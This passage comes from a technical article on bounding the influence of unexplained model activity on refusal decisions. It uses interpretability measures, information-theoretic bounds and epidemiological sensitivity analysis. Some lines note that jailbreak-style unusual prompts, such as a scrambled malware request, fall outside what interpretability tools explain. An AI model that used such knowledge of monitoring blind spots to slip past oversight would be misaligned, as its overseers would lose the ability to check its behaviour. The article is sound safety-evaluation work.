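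Loss also doesn't measure changes in the probabilities of tokens that did not come next. The KL divergence compares the whole distribution before and after, and is 0 only when nothing has changed. Ognev and colleagues report an average of 0.274, which means that a token drawn from the intact model's distribution keeps, on geometric average, 76% of its probability. That is a substantial change for models that had recovered 96% of the loss.

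None of these measures tests refusals specifically. Ordinary text contains few requests that a model should refuse, so a dictionary can do well on average while leaving out most of what matters for the decision to refuse.

### A few extreme activations distort the figures

Variance explained has a problem of its own. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models. A few entries of the activation vector take enormous values at a few token positions, which later layers use to direct attention. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

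unexplained share = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the second is small because 1 − w is small. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for this model explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, that unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. The extreme values can be nearly the same for every input, so differences between requests are more likely to lie in the variance outside the dominant direction.

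The size of this effect in published dictionaries depends on how their makers prepared the data. For Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries from Google, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the overall unexplained share. For the original Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, it is only 2–5% higher. For Qwen Scope it is typically about 99 times the overall share, but removing the most extreme 0.8% of activations brings the ratio down to about 1.03. Readers can learn little from a variance figure unless they know whether it includes these activations.

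The same direction can mislead researchers who choose which features to describe by zeroing each one in turn and picking those whose removal does the most damage. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in a second dictionary trained on the same data from a different random start. Among 50 features picked at random, about 27 had no match. Each dictionary had represented the dominant direction with a different set of features.

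The type of replacement also affected the ranking. When Delisle and Tan replaced feature strengths at every token with random draws from the feature's own values, only 4% of the top 50 had a match. When they replaced strengths only where the feature was active, and with nonzero values, 83% had a match. In Pythia-1.4B, however, only 27.5% had a match under this second method. Removing the dominant direction before training the dictionary and adding it back afterwards raised the matched share to at least 73% in every affected model.

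### Neurons

The number of neurons that matter depends on which ones researchers count. Tigges and colleagues removed 92.2% of the activations they counted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised its loss by 2.9%, but they counted only some of the model's neurons. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that each layer contains many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token and layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. They left alone another expert that processes every token.

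When inneratom-ai included that shared expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose from about 8% to about 18%. When all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% of them must be kept to stay within the same rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model, which has no experts, needs 21.5% of its neurons, or about 286,000 per token. Each of these neurons would need a checked description before the MLP activity counted as named.

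Under the same illustrative scaling curve as before, with an exponent of −0.05, the 2.9% corresponds to losing 44% of the training compute. The descriptions also only partly capture a neuron's strong activations. Neurons have most of their influence at these extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace a single output back through many layers, which shows where the unnamed part enters the computation. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of features to imitate the MLP blocks. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. When the largest dictionary for an 18-layer model replaced the MLP blocks, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original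 on 50% of the test prompts, which were limited to ones the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for the same kind of dictionary on GPT-2 Small.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error back at every layer, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. Each added error appears in the graph as an error node, which influences other nodes but has no inputs, so the tracing stops there. In one example graph, features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the input to the other nodes, weighted by importance, and errors supplied the rest. Only 61% of the paths from the prompt to the output, weighted by strength, contained no error nodes. The second figure is lower because a single error node anywhere on a path excludes that path. If two steps are each 80%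 free of error, together they are only 64% free of it. Both scores count a feature as explained even if nobody has described it.

Reducing a graph to fewer nodes to make it readable leaves out still more. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the first measure, and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

In another example, a user scrambles the letters of a request for malware that searches for passwords, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The graph shows refusal-related features at the start of the reply, but nobody can trace what activated them. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the prompt being unlike the text they trained the dictionary on. Attempts to get around refusals are often unusual in the same way, so an average over ordinary prompts probably understates the unnamed part on the requests that matter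 most for safety.

### Whether errors do more damage than their size suggests

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. This changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. Sparse autoencoders seemed to be missing the directions the model is most sensitive to.

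Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that random directions were an unfair comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly points where the model's activations rarely occur. They instead used the difference between two other activations as the direction. On average, the dictionary's error was then roughly as harmful as a realistic change of the same size, although the results varied considerably between layers. The error was still more harmful than random noise of that size.

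Engels and colleagues studied what the errors consist of. They could predict about half of the error vector, and between 70% and 95% of the variation in its size, from the activation. In the middle layers they studied, the part of the error that a linear function cannot predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. This part also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. If the pattern continues, larger dictionaries of the same kind will keep shrinking the predictable part but leave a remainder that still affects the output.

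End-to-end autoencoders, a later kind of dictionary, learn to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Lee and Heimersheim note that they generally have a large reconstruction error but a low KL divergence, so a tester who judged them by variance explained would underrate them. For a bound on decisions, the change in the output is the figure to report. Most work since then has still reported variance, which is why Delisle and Tan's correction matters.

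### Compensation in later layers

Even a direct measurement of the output can understate how much the unnamed part contributed to the original decision, because later layers respond to the edit and may recover what the tester removed. The edit changes only one token position, so attention can still fetch similar information from the others. A small measured effect accurately describes what happens after this edit, but it does not show that changing the same content at every position at once would be harmless.

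Replacing the unnamed part may also activate features that had no role in the original run, because the unnamed part can contain features that suppress them. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that stay inactive because features for familiar names suppress them. Attribution graphs omit inactive features by default, so they don't show which features could be activated this way. If the decision flips for this reason, the unnamed part did affect it, but by suppressing other features rather than by supporting the refusal directly.

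### Unnatural activations

Part of the measured effect may come from the mismatch between one request's named part and another's unnamed part. In Delisle and Tan's example, several features may together rebuild the dominant direction while their contributions in other directions cancel out, so removing one feature leaves the others' contributions uncancelled. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. The damage mostly resulted from how the dictionary had divided up the activation. The same could happen if a named and an undescribed feature cancel each other and a tester replaces only the undescribed one.

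Models also respond differently to changes in real and artificial activations. Changing a real GPT-2 activation has little effect on the output until the change reaches a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that vectors assembled from dictionary features lack this range where changes have little effect, even when their statistics resemble those of real activations. The output may therefore be more sensitive to changes in a spliced vector than to changes in the activations from either original request, which would make the unnamed part look more influential than it is.

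One check is to splice in the unnamed part from a paraphrase of the same request. If this flips nearly as many decisions as a random donor does, the splicing itself probably accounts for much of the effect. In the running example, if paraphrases flipped decisions at a rate of 0.03, little of the 0.04 could be attributed to the content of the unnamed part.

### Interactions

Effects that depend on each other can hide completely in an average. Suppose that a model refuses only when a named feature and an undescribed feature are both active, which makes refusal an AND gate. In a separate invented test, each of the four combinations occurs on 500 requests. The testers replace the undescribed feature's activity with that of a random donor, so it is active after the replacement in half of the cases:

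| Features active originally | Requests | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Named only | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| Undescribed only | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |

Of the 2,000 decisions, 500 have flipped, and the absolute change in refusal probability averages 0.25. The refusal rate is still 25%, so comparing only the rates before and after would suggest that the unnamed part has no average effect. Comparing decisions request by request reveals the gate. Zeroing the unnamed part would also reveal it in this test, since refusals would fall from 500 to none. But if the testers had used only requests on which the named feature is inactive, zeroing would have changed no decisions. They need requests with the named part in each of its states.

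Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far the effects of features are from additive. For each prompt, they keep or remove different subsets of the 16 most active features and record the model's response. They then predict the response as a constant plus one fixed effect for each feature kept, choosing the values that fit best. The first-order residual is the share of the variation in responses that this sum fails to explain. For an AND gate with two features, the responses to the four subsets are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best sum predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, each off by 0.25. The mean squared error is 1/16 and the variance is 3/16, so the residual is 1/3.

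In one test, Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to the activations of Llama-3.1 8B and measured the response on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. The first-order residual was 0.64, almost twice that of the AND gate. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of directions lowered it to 0.39, so single effects and pairs together still left a good deal of the response unpredicted. Both figures include some error from fitting the predictions to a limited number of combinations.

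Interactions were much weaker in many of the simpler tasks. For example, the median first-order residual was 0.02 when Mistral-7B had to make a verb agree with its subject. The size of the edit seems to matter, since removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings. Replacing a whole unnamed part is a large edit, so it will probably produce more interaction than these simple tasks suggest. Better reconstruction doesn't prevent the problem either. Across six autoencoders for Gemma-3 1B, the share of variance left unexplained had almost no relation to how often the summed effects pointed in the wrong direction.

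Testers therefore can't bound the unnamed part's effect by removing its features one at a time and adding up the changes. Suppose removing any one of 100 undescribed features changes the refusal probability by at most 0.001, so the changes add up to at most 0.1. Removing all 100 together could still change every decision if each feature alone is enough to sustain a refusal, because the other 99 sustain it when only one is removed.

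## Turning a measured change into a bound on outputs

In the running example, resampling the unnamed part changed the refusal probability by 0.04 on average. That figure applies to one decision under one judging rule. Testers may also want to bound outcomes that nobody scored, such as the chance that a reply opens with a particular word. Standard theorems from information theory give such bounds. The applications below to a model's unnamed part are new, and their numbers are invented.

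Let P be the full model's probability distribution over the next token, and Q the distribution when the model runs on its named part, with zero, an average or a donor's activity in place of the rest. An event A is any set of tokens, such as all the tokens that could start a refusal. Total variation is the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) for any event, and the KL divergence is an average log ratio:

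TV = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL is the nat. Suppose P gives "Sorry", "Sure" and all other tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and Q gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The total variation is 0.10 and the KL is 0.027 nats. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV ≤ √(KL/2)

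In this example the right-hand side is 0.116, slightly above the true 0.10. A KL of 0.02 nats at the first answer token allows a shift of at most √0.01 = 0.10 in the probability of any event. If the model starts a refusal with probability 0.95 when it runs on its named part, the full model does so with probability 0.85 or more. When testers switch off random sampling, the model always picks the most likely token. A shift of 0.10 can lower the top token's probability by 0.10 and raise another's by the same amount, so the bound guarantees the same choice only if the top token leads by more than 0.20 under Q.

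For a single token, testers can compute the total variation directly, without Pinsker's inequality. KL is still useful because papers often report it and because it adds up across the tokens of a long text, whose total variation nobody can compute.

### Rare events

Pinsker's inequality is weak for rare events. Suppose the model, running on its named part, starts to comply with a dangerous request with probability 0.0001. A KL of 0.02 would then allow the full model a probability of just over 10%. A sharper limit comes from the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state in a general form. Sorting outputs into groups can never increase the KL between two distributions. If the groups are "A happened" and "A did not happen", with p = P(A) and q = Q(A), this gives

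p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

A computer can solve this for p numerically, though there is no formula for the solution. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the resulting bound is always at least as tight as Pinsker's. For q = 0.0001 and a KL of 0.02, p can be at most 0.0063, or about 0.6%. This is much tighter than Pinsker's 10%, but still 63 times the probability under Q.

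The limit on p depends on the direction of the KL. If the 0.02 is instead KL(Q‖P), which averages over the altered model's outputs, the limit is about 2%.

### Long replies and agent runs

The KL between two distributions over whole replies is the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over replies that the full model writes. This is the chain rule for KL, which *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) uses for sequences of decisions. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token reply has a total KL of 4 nats. Pinsker's inequality then only limits the shift in probability to 1.41, which rules nothing out because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), always gives a bound below 1, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) calculates that it is tighter than Pinsker's above 1.594 nats. At 4 nats, it gives a bound of 0.99.

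| Tokens at 0.02 nats each | Total KL | Largest shift in any event | Largest P(A) if Q(A) = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 80 | 1.6 | 0.89 | 23% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.99 | 51% |

After 200 tokens, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under Q could be more likely than not in the full model. Ognev and colleagues measured an average of 0.274 nats per token, which would add up to 4 nats in 15 tokens. That average covers only reconstruction error.

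An AI agent may write 100,000 tokens in one run. Keeping the shift within 0.10 over the whole run would require an average KL of 0.0000002 nats per token, far below what any published dictionary achieves. Text that the agent's tools return adds nothing to the total KL, as long as the tools respond to the same action in the same way.

These KL totals count every change in wording, including a switch between synonyms, so two models could be 4 nats apart and still refuse exactly the same requests. For long replies, testers therefore have to score the outcome itself, as in the running example. They then lose the protection against outcomes nobody scored, which was the reason for using KL.

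### What an average KL hides

Most papers report KL as an average over inputs. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the data-processing bound still holds after averaging, so an average KL limits the change in an average rate, but not the change on any one request. An average of 0.02 nats over 2,000 requests is a total of 40 nats, and 4.5 nats can be enough to raise the probability of a harmful answer on one request from 1% to 99%. The average could therefore be 0.02 even if the unnamed part completely reversed eight decisions and changed nothing else.

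uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measured how uneven the KL can be. They resampled everything outside three published circuits in small models, combining 1,000 inputs with 1,000 donors for each circuit, which gave a million pairs. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a necklace to" with the right name. The KL between the full model and the circuit averaged 5.15 nats, but it exceeded 10.81 on one pair in a thousand and reached 14.64 on the worst.

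The worst input pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active around romantic objects. Their test was probably harsher than the original test, in which the two inputs differed only in the names. Still, an average would mostly miss an unnamed part that matters only in rare contexts.

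They recommend reporting a high percentile and prove how many tests that takes. With 1,282 independent tests, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 tests. Both bounds apply only to inputs from the same source as the sample.

### The first-order bound

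Measuring a KL takes a run of the model for every replacement, but a gradient gives a cheaper estimate. Let s be the refusal score, meaning the logit of the token that starts a refusal minus the logit of the token that starts a compliant answer. The gradient g lists how fast s changes with each number in the activation vector h, and one backward pass through the later layers computes all of it. Let r be the vector that the test subtracts at the site. If testers zero the unnamed part u, r is u itself, and if they replace it with a donor's u′, r is u − u′. Then

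s(h) − s(h − r) ≈ g·r, and |g·r| ≤ |g||r|

where |g| and |r| are the lengths of the vectors. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if r lies along the direction of g.

In the earlier three-number example, u is (0.2, 1.4, 2.5). Suppose that g is (0.5, 0, 1) and that the score starts at 2.2, which corresponds to odds of nine to one for refusal. Zeroing u lowers the score by about 2.6, so compliance becomes more likely than refusal. Zeroing any unnamed part of the same length could lower the score by at most about 3.2. Replacing u with the donor's (−0.3, 0.8, 2.2) lowers the score by only 0.55, and refusal stays about five times as likely as compliance. The same gradient works for every donor, so testers can estimate the effect of all 1,999 other requests in the test and then run the model on the few with the worst estimates.

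In a real model, the worst case and the typical case are much further apart. The dot product g·r equals |g||r| times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For a random direction in d dimensions, that cosine is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/64 at d = 4,096. If |g||r| is 6.4, the worst direction could change the odds between refusal and compliance by a factor of 600, while a random direction would typically change them by about 10%.

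Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, found the same ratio when they added noise to the inputs of image classifiers. For an input with d dimensions, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as large as worst-case noise to change the label, provided the boundary between labels is not too curved. If the noise takes the worst direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to about √(d/m). With m = 41 and d = 4,096, the factor is about 10 instead of 64. Even a small set of unnamed features could therefore combine into a direction far more harmful than a random one.

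The unnamed part also isn't random, because training shaped it together with the layers that use it. The errors of sparse autoencoders can do more damage than random noise of the same size. So testers can't use the factor of 1/64 as a bound, but they can calculate the actual cosine for each request and report it next to the worst case.

### When the linear estimate fails

The estimate g·r assumes that the gradient is constant from h to h − r. The layer that supports refusal only when the third number is above 1 is a case where the estimate fails. That number is 2.5, so a small change has no effect and the gradient and g·r are both zero, but zeroing the unnamed part flips the decision. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that gradient estimates miss saturated attention. That case is similar because the attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, so a small change barely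 affects the head.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error of this estimate, known as attribution patching. The largest part of this error is usually ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, and the remainder grows with the cube of |r|. They compared the estimates with measured effects in 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

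Adding the quadratic term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, the change in activation was so large that the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Applying the correction in five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. Zhang and Wang also estimated an upper limit for the remainder. This limit held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B, so even the corrected estimate does not give a guaranteed bound.

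Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors tend to share a sign and recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many requests does not cancel them. Because the errors are regular, they can be partly corrected. On a factual recall task, corrections learned from exact measurements on some prompts reduced the error in average effects on other prompts by 75% to 79%.

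Such repairs may not work for some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.089 between estimated and measured effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. The type of change with the largest estimated positive effect had a negative measured effect. Gradients are therefore best used to choose what to measure. A strict version of the bound would use the largest gradient anywhere between h and h − r, and finding that gradient requires methods that prove limits for whole regions of activations.

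### How much patching effects vary between inputs

Every measured average also has sampling error, which depends on how much the effect varies between inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation in GPT-2 small by replacing the activity passing through one connection at a time and recording the exact effect on each input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. When the effects were estimated from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

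They then tested how this affects circuits. For GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, they resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement and searched for the circuit again each time, using gradient-based methods. Averaged over the models and three language tasks, two such circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The overlap was about 80% with freshly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts. Changing the search settings could reduce it to below 10%. The search uses a cutoff to decide whether to include each connection, so part of this instability comes from small differences in scores near the cutoff. A bound on one average effect has no cutoff and should be more stable, but variation between inputs still affects it.

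In the running example, the usual 95% margin of error around 0.04 is about ±0.002 if the 800 flips are spread over 800 requests, and about ±0.009 if they all come from 80 requests. A tester who treats all 20,000 reruns as independent would report ±0.003 in both cases, but ten reruns of one request are not ten independent tests.

### Intervals that remain valid while data come in

The usual margin of error assumes that testers fix the number of tests in advance. But they often check the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. Each check is another chance to mistake chance variation for a real effect, so the true error rate can be far above 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts a solution from statistics called a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after each test. There is a 95% probability that every interval in the sequence contains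 the true average, so testers can stop whenever they like.

The method requires a score between 0 and 1, a stated source of inputs and a stated rule for choosing interventions. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of √(ln 40/(2n)) for any distribution of scores, which is ±0.030 for 2,000 tests. If n is not fixed in advance, a simple confidence sequence can divide the 5% error allowance among all possible stopping points, but this widens the margin at 2,000 tests to ±0.070, which is too wide to be of much use for an average score of 0.04.

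Asiaee's preferred version is based on betting. For each candidate value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the candidate is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rules out every candidate for which the capital reaches 20. If the candidate is 0.10 and no decision flips, a gambler who bets on low scores at the highest stake Asiaee allows multiplies the capital by 1.05 with each request and passes 20 at the 62nd. The testers could then report an average effect below 0.10.

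Asiaee tried both methods on GPT-2 small, using the same task of completing a sentence with the right name. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that returned when researchers restored a circuit's activity in a corrupted run. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the average score was 0.972. Certifying that the average was at least 0.90 took 102 runs with the betting method and 1,875 with the simpler one. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about ±0.005 with the betting method and about ±0.070 with the simpler one.

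In a second experiment, Asiaee built reduced versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. He tested whether they still agreed with the original when some of the internal activity in both was swapped for activity from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with half the units agreed 99% of the time, and the betting method certified at least 90% agreement after 64 runs. When the chance was 50%, the same version agreed only 69% of the time, and no reduced version could be certified. How informative the interval is therefore depends on which interventions are chosen.

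To test the guarantee, Asiaee simulated a tester who checks the interval after every 10 samples and stops as soon as it excludes a chosen value. Over 500 repetitions, the 95% betting intervals contained the true average 96.6% of the time. The method also lets testers concentrate on suspected failures and reweight the results, but ordinary random sampling needed fewer runs in the median, both to certify a good reduced network and to show that a poor one fell short.

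To bound the unnamed part, testers could score each request by the share of its reruns that end in a different decision. KL has no upper limit, so testers would have to cap it before using the method. Asiaee thinks capping is often acceptable, because extreme values can come from unnatural activations. But in a safety test, a cap would also hide the few requests on which the unnamed part matters most. Testers who try several layers or replacements and report the lowest result need a further correction, such as dividing the 5% error allowance by the number of attempts.

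## How strong an unnamed feature must be to explain a finding away

Computing the bounds in the previous section requires editing the model's activity and rerunning it. An outside auditor may receive only a test record listing, for each of the 2,000 requests, whether "harmful request" was active and whether the model refused. The model refuses 90% of requests with the feature active and 15% without it, a ratio of 6. The auditor has to judge whether an unnamed feature could account for the whole ratio. Epidemiologists studying cigarettes in the 1950s had a similar problem, because they had to rule out hidden causes of disease but could not assign people to smoke. Applying their published formulas to refusals is new here, and the numbers in this example are invented.

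### Smoking and lung cancer

By the late 1950s, several large studies had found that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports a factor of about 60 for heavy smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer.

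Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), granted that such a gene might exist, but calculated that to produce a ninefold risk by itself, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes their conclusion that "no such agent has been found or suggested". *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls their work the first sensitivity analysis and arguably still the most successful.

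The condition takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that smoking does nothing and a trait U, which a person either has or lacks, does all the harm. Let p₁ be the share of smokers with the trait and p₀ the share of non-smokers. Let r₁ be the risk of cancer with the trait and r₀ the risk without it. The observed risk ratio is then

RR = (p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀) / (p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀)

Leppälä (2023) completes the proof in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* using the fact that a fraction made by adding two numerators and two denominators lies between the two original fractions. Here those fractions are p₁/p₀ and (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). The trait is more common among smokers, so p₁/p₀ is the larger of the two, and RR can be at most p₁/p₀. If we divide the top and bottom of the formula by r₀, the top is at most r₁/r₀ and the bottom is at least 1, so RR can also be at most r₁/r₀, the trait's effect. Cornfield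 and colleagues proved only the p₁/p₀ limit, and Schlesselman added the other in 1978.

The same algebra holds if U is a mediator. A feature in a later layer that passes on the effect of "harmful request" could therefore meet both conditions without casting doubt on the finding, so the auditor has to check the order of the layers.

Fisher was partly right about the gene, since Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking behaviour and lung cancer. At a given level of smoking, the odds of cancer are about 1.7 times as high for people with two copies as for people with none. By the condition above, a trait that weak can produce a ratio of at most about 1.7.

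### The bounding factor and the E-value

Cornfield's condition limits each of the trait's two associations separately. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined them, and allowed U to have any number of levels or to stand for several hidden causes at once. They define two strengths:

- a is the largest value, over all levels k of U, of P(U = k | exposed) / P(U = k | unexposed).
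- b is the highest probability of the outcome at any level of U divided by the lowest. The analyst works this out separately for exposed and unexposed people and takes the larger result.

If the study has measured other confounders, both definitions apply among people who have the same values of those confounders. The quantity a compares how common a level of U is in the two groups. It does not measure how much U raises the chance of exposure, and Leppälä points out that no bound of this kind exists for that increase.

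For a trait with two levels, a is p₁/p₀ and b is r₁/r₀, so the formula for RR becomes

RR = (1 + (b − 1)p₁) / (1 + (b − 1)p₁/a)

This rises with p₁ and is largest when every exposed person has the trait. Setting p₁ = 1 gives the bounding factor:

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

The true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by B. This also holds when U has many levels, because the risk at each level is a weighted average of the highest and lowest risks. U therefore acts like a two-level trait whose p₁/p₀ is at most a.

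The E-value is the common value of a and b at which B equals RR. Writing E for both gives

E² / (2E − 1) = RR, or E² − 2RR·E + RR = 0, so E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

Ding and VanderWeele check the formulas on an early study in which smokers had 10.73 times the risk of lung cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.02 to 14.36. Cornfield's condition requires a and b to be at least 10.73 each. But a gene with those strengths has a bounding factor of 5.63, which would leave a risk ratio of at least 1.91. The E-value is 20.95, or 15.52 for the lower confidence limit, so Fisher's gene was even less plausible than Cornfield and colleagues had calculated.

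The study of formula-fed infants found a risk ratio of 3.9. VanderWeele and Ding treat smoking as the unmeasured confounder and suppose that it was twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed and that it quadrupled the infants' risk. B is then 1.6, so adjusting for smoking would leave a risk ratio of at least 2.4. The E-value is 7.26 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower confidence limit of 1.8.

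A statistically significant finding can still be easy to explain away. VanderWeele and Ding also cite a risk ratio of 0.80 for childhood leukaemia among breast-fed children, with a p-value below 0.001. For a ratio below 1, the E-value formula uses the inverse, here 1.25, which gives an E-value of only 1.8. More data would narrow the confidence interval but would not make the association stronger.

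### What the formulas give for the refusal test

For a risk ratio of 6, the E-value is 6 + √30, or 11.5. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.17 to 6.96, and the E-value for the lower limit is 9.8. An unnamed feature that is three times as common where the named one is active, and that quadruples refusals, has a bounding factor of 12/6 = 2, so it would leave a ratio of at least 3.

The E-value is one point on a curve. If a is known, b must be at least RR(a − 1)/(a − RR) to explain the whole ratio:

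| How many times as common the unnamed feature is where "harmful request" is active (a) | How many times as likely it must make refusal (b) |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | No value is large enough |
| 7 | 36 |
| 8 | 21 |
| 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 8.1 |
| 49 | 6.7 |

The undescribed feature that explained the whole association in the earlier table of refusals is 7.7 times as common and makes refusal 26 times as likely. Its B is 6.1, just enough. A feature at the E-value itself would produce figures like these, rounded to whole requests:

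| | "Harmful request" active | "Harmful request" not active |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed feature active | 900 refusals of 1,000 | 78 refusals of 87 |
| Unnamed feature not active | No requests | 72 refusals of 913 |

"Harmful request" has no effect here. The unnamed feature has to be active on all 1,000 requests in the left column because the formula assumes the worst case, p₁ = 1.

### Refusals or compliance

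The auditor could just as well count the requests the model complies with. The model complies with 85% of requests when "harmful request" is inactive and 10% when it is active. The ratio is now 8.5 and the E-value 16.5, although the model and the data are the same.

The undescribed feature also looks stronger under this coding. In the earlier table of refusals, it is absent from 88% of requests in one group and 8% in the other, a factor of 11, and its absence makes compliance 38.5 times as likely. These strengths give a B of 8.7, which is again just enough to explain the finding away. An auditor who compares 16.5 with strengths measured on refusals would overrate the finding. The test plan should fix the coding in advance, because an auditor who can choose it later can report the more favorable number.

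Two other scales give the same result whichever outcome the auditor counts. The first is the odds ratio, which is 51 here. Leppälä proves a version of Cornfield's condition for odds ratios, which implies that a hidden two-level trait that explains everything must have an odds ratio of at least 51 with both the named feature and the outcome. For the second, VanderWeele and Ding suggest using the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio when the outcome is common. That gives 7.1 here, and an E-value of 13.8. They consider the approximation fairly good when the outcome probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and those in the refusal test are at the edge of that range.

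The difference between the refusal rates is also the same under both codings, 75 percentage points. Ding and VanderWeele show that, for an unnamed feature that is either active or inactive to explain this difference away, the difference in how common the feature is in the two groups, multiplied by the difference it makes to the refusal rate, must be at least 0.75. Each of those differences must therefore be at least 75 points. This may be the easiest version to explain to a decision-maker, but it weakens as the number of levels of U grows, and a set of unnamed features has very many levels. The ratio version does not weaken. Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* traces epidemiologists' habit of judging causes by ratios to the 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues. There is less reason to follow that habit for refusals, which are common, than for lung cancer.

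A common outcome also limits how large the risk ratio can be. If the model refuses 15% of requests without the named feature, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.15, or 6.7, even if the named feature guarantees a refusal, and the E-value cannot exceed 12.8. If the model refused half of them, the E-value could not exceed 3.4. A low E-value for a common outcome may therefore reflect the baseline rate more than a weak finding. This limit does not apply to the hidden feature, because an average refusal rate of 50% may combine one group at 99% with another at 1%. Sjölander (2020) proves in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* that the observed data never rule out any values of a and b of 1 or more.

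### Bounds from the data alone

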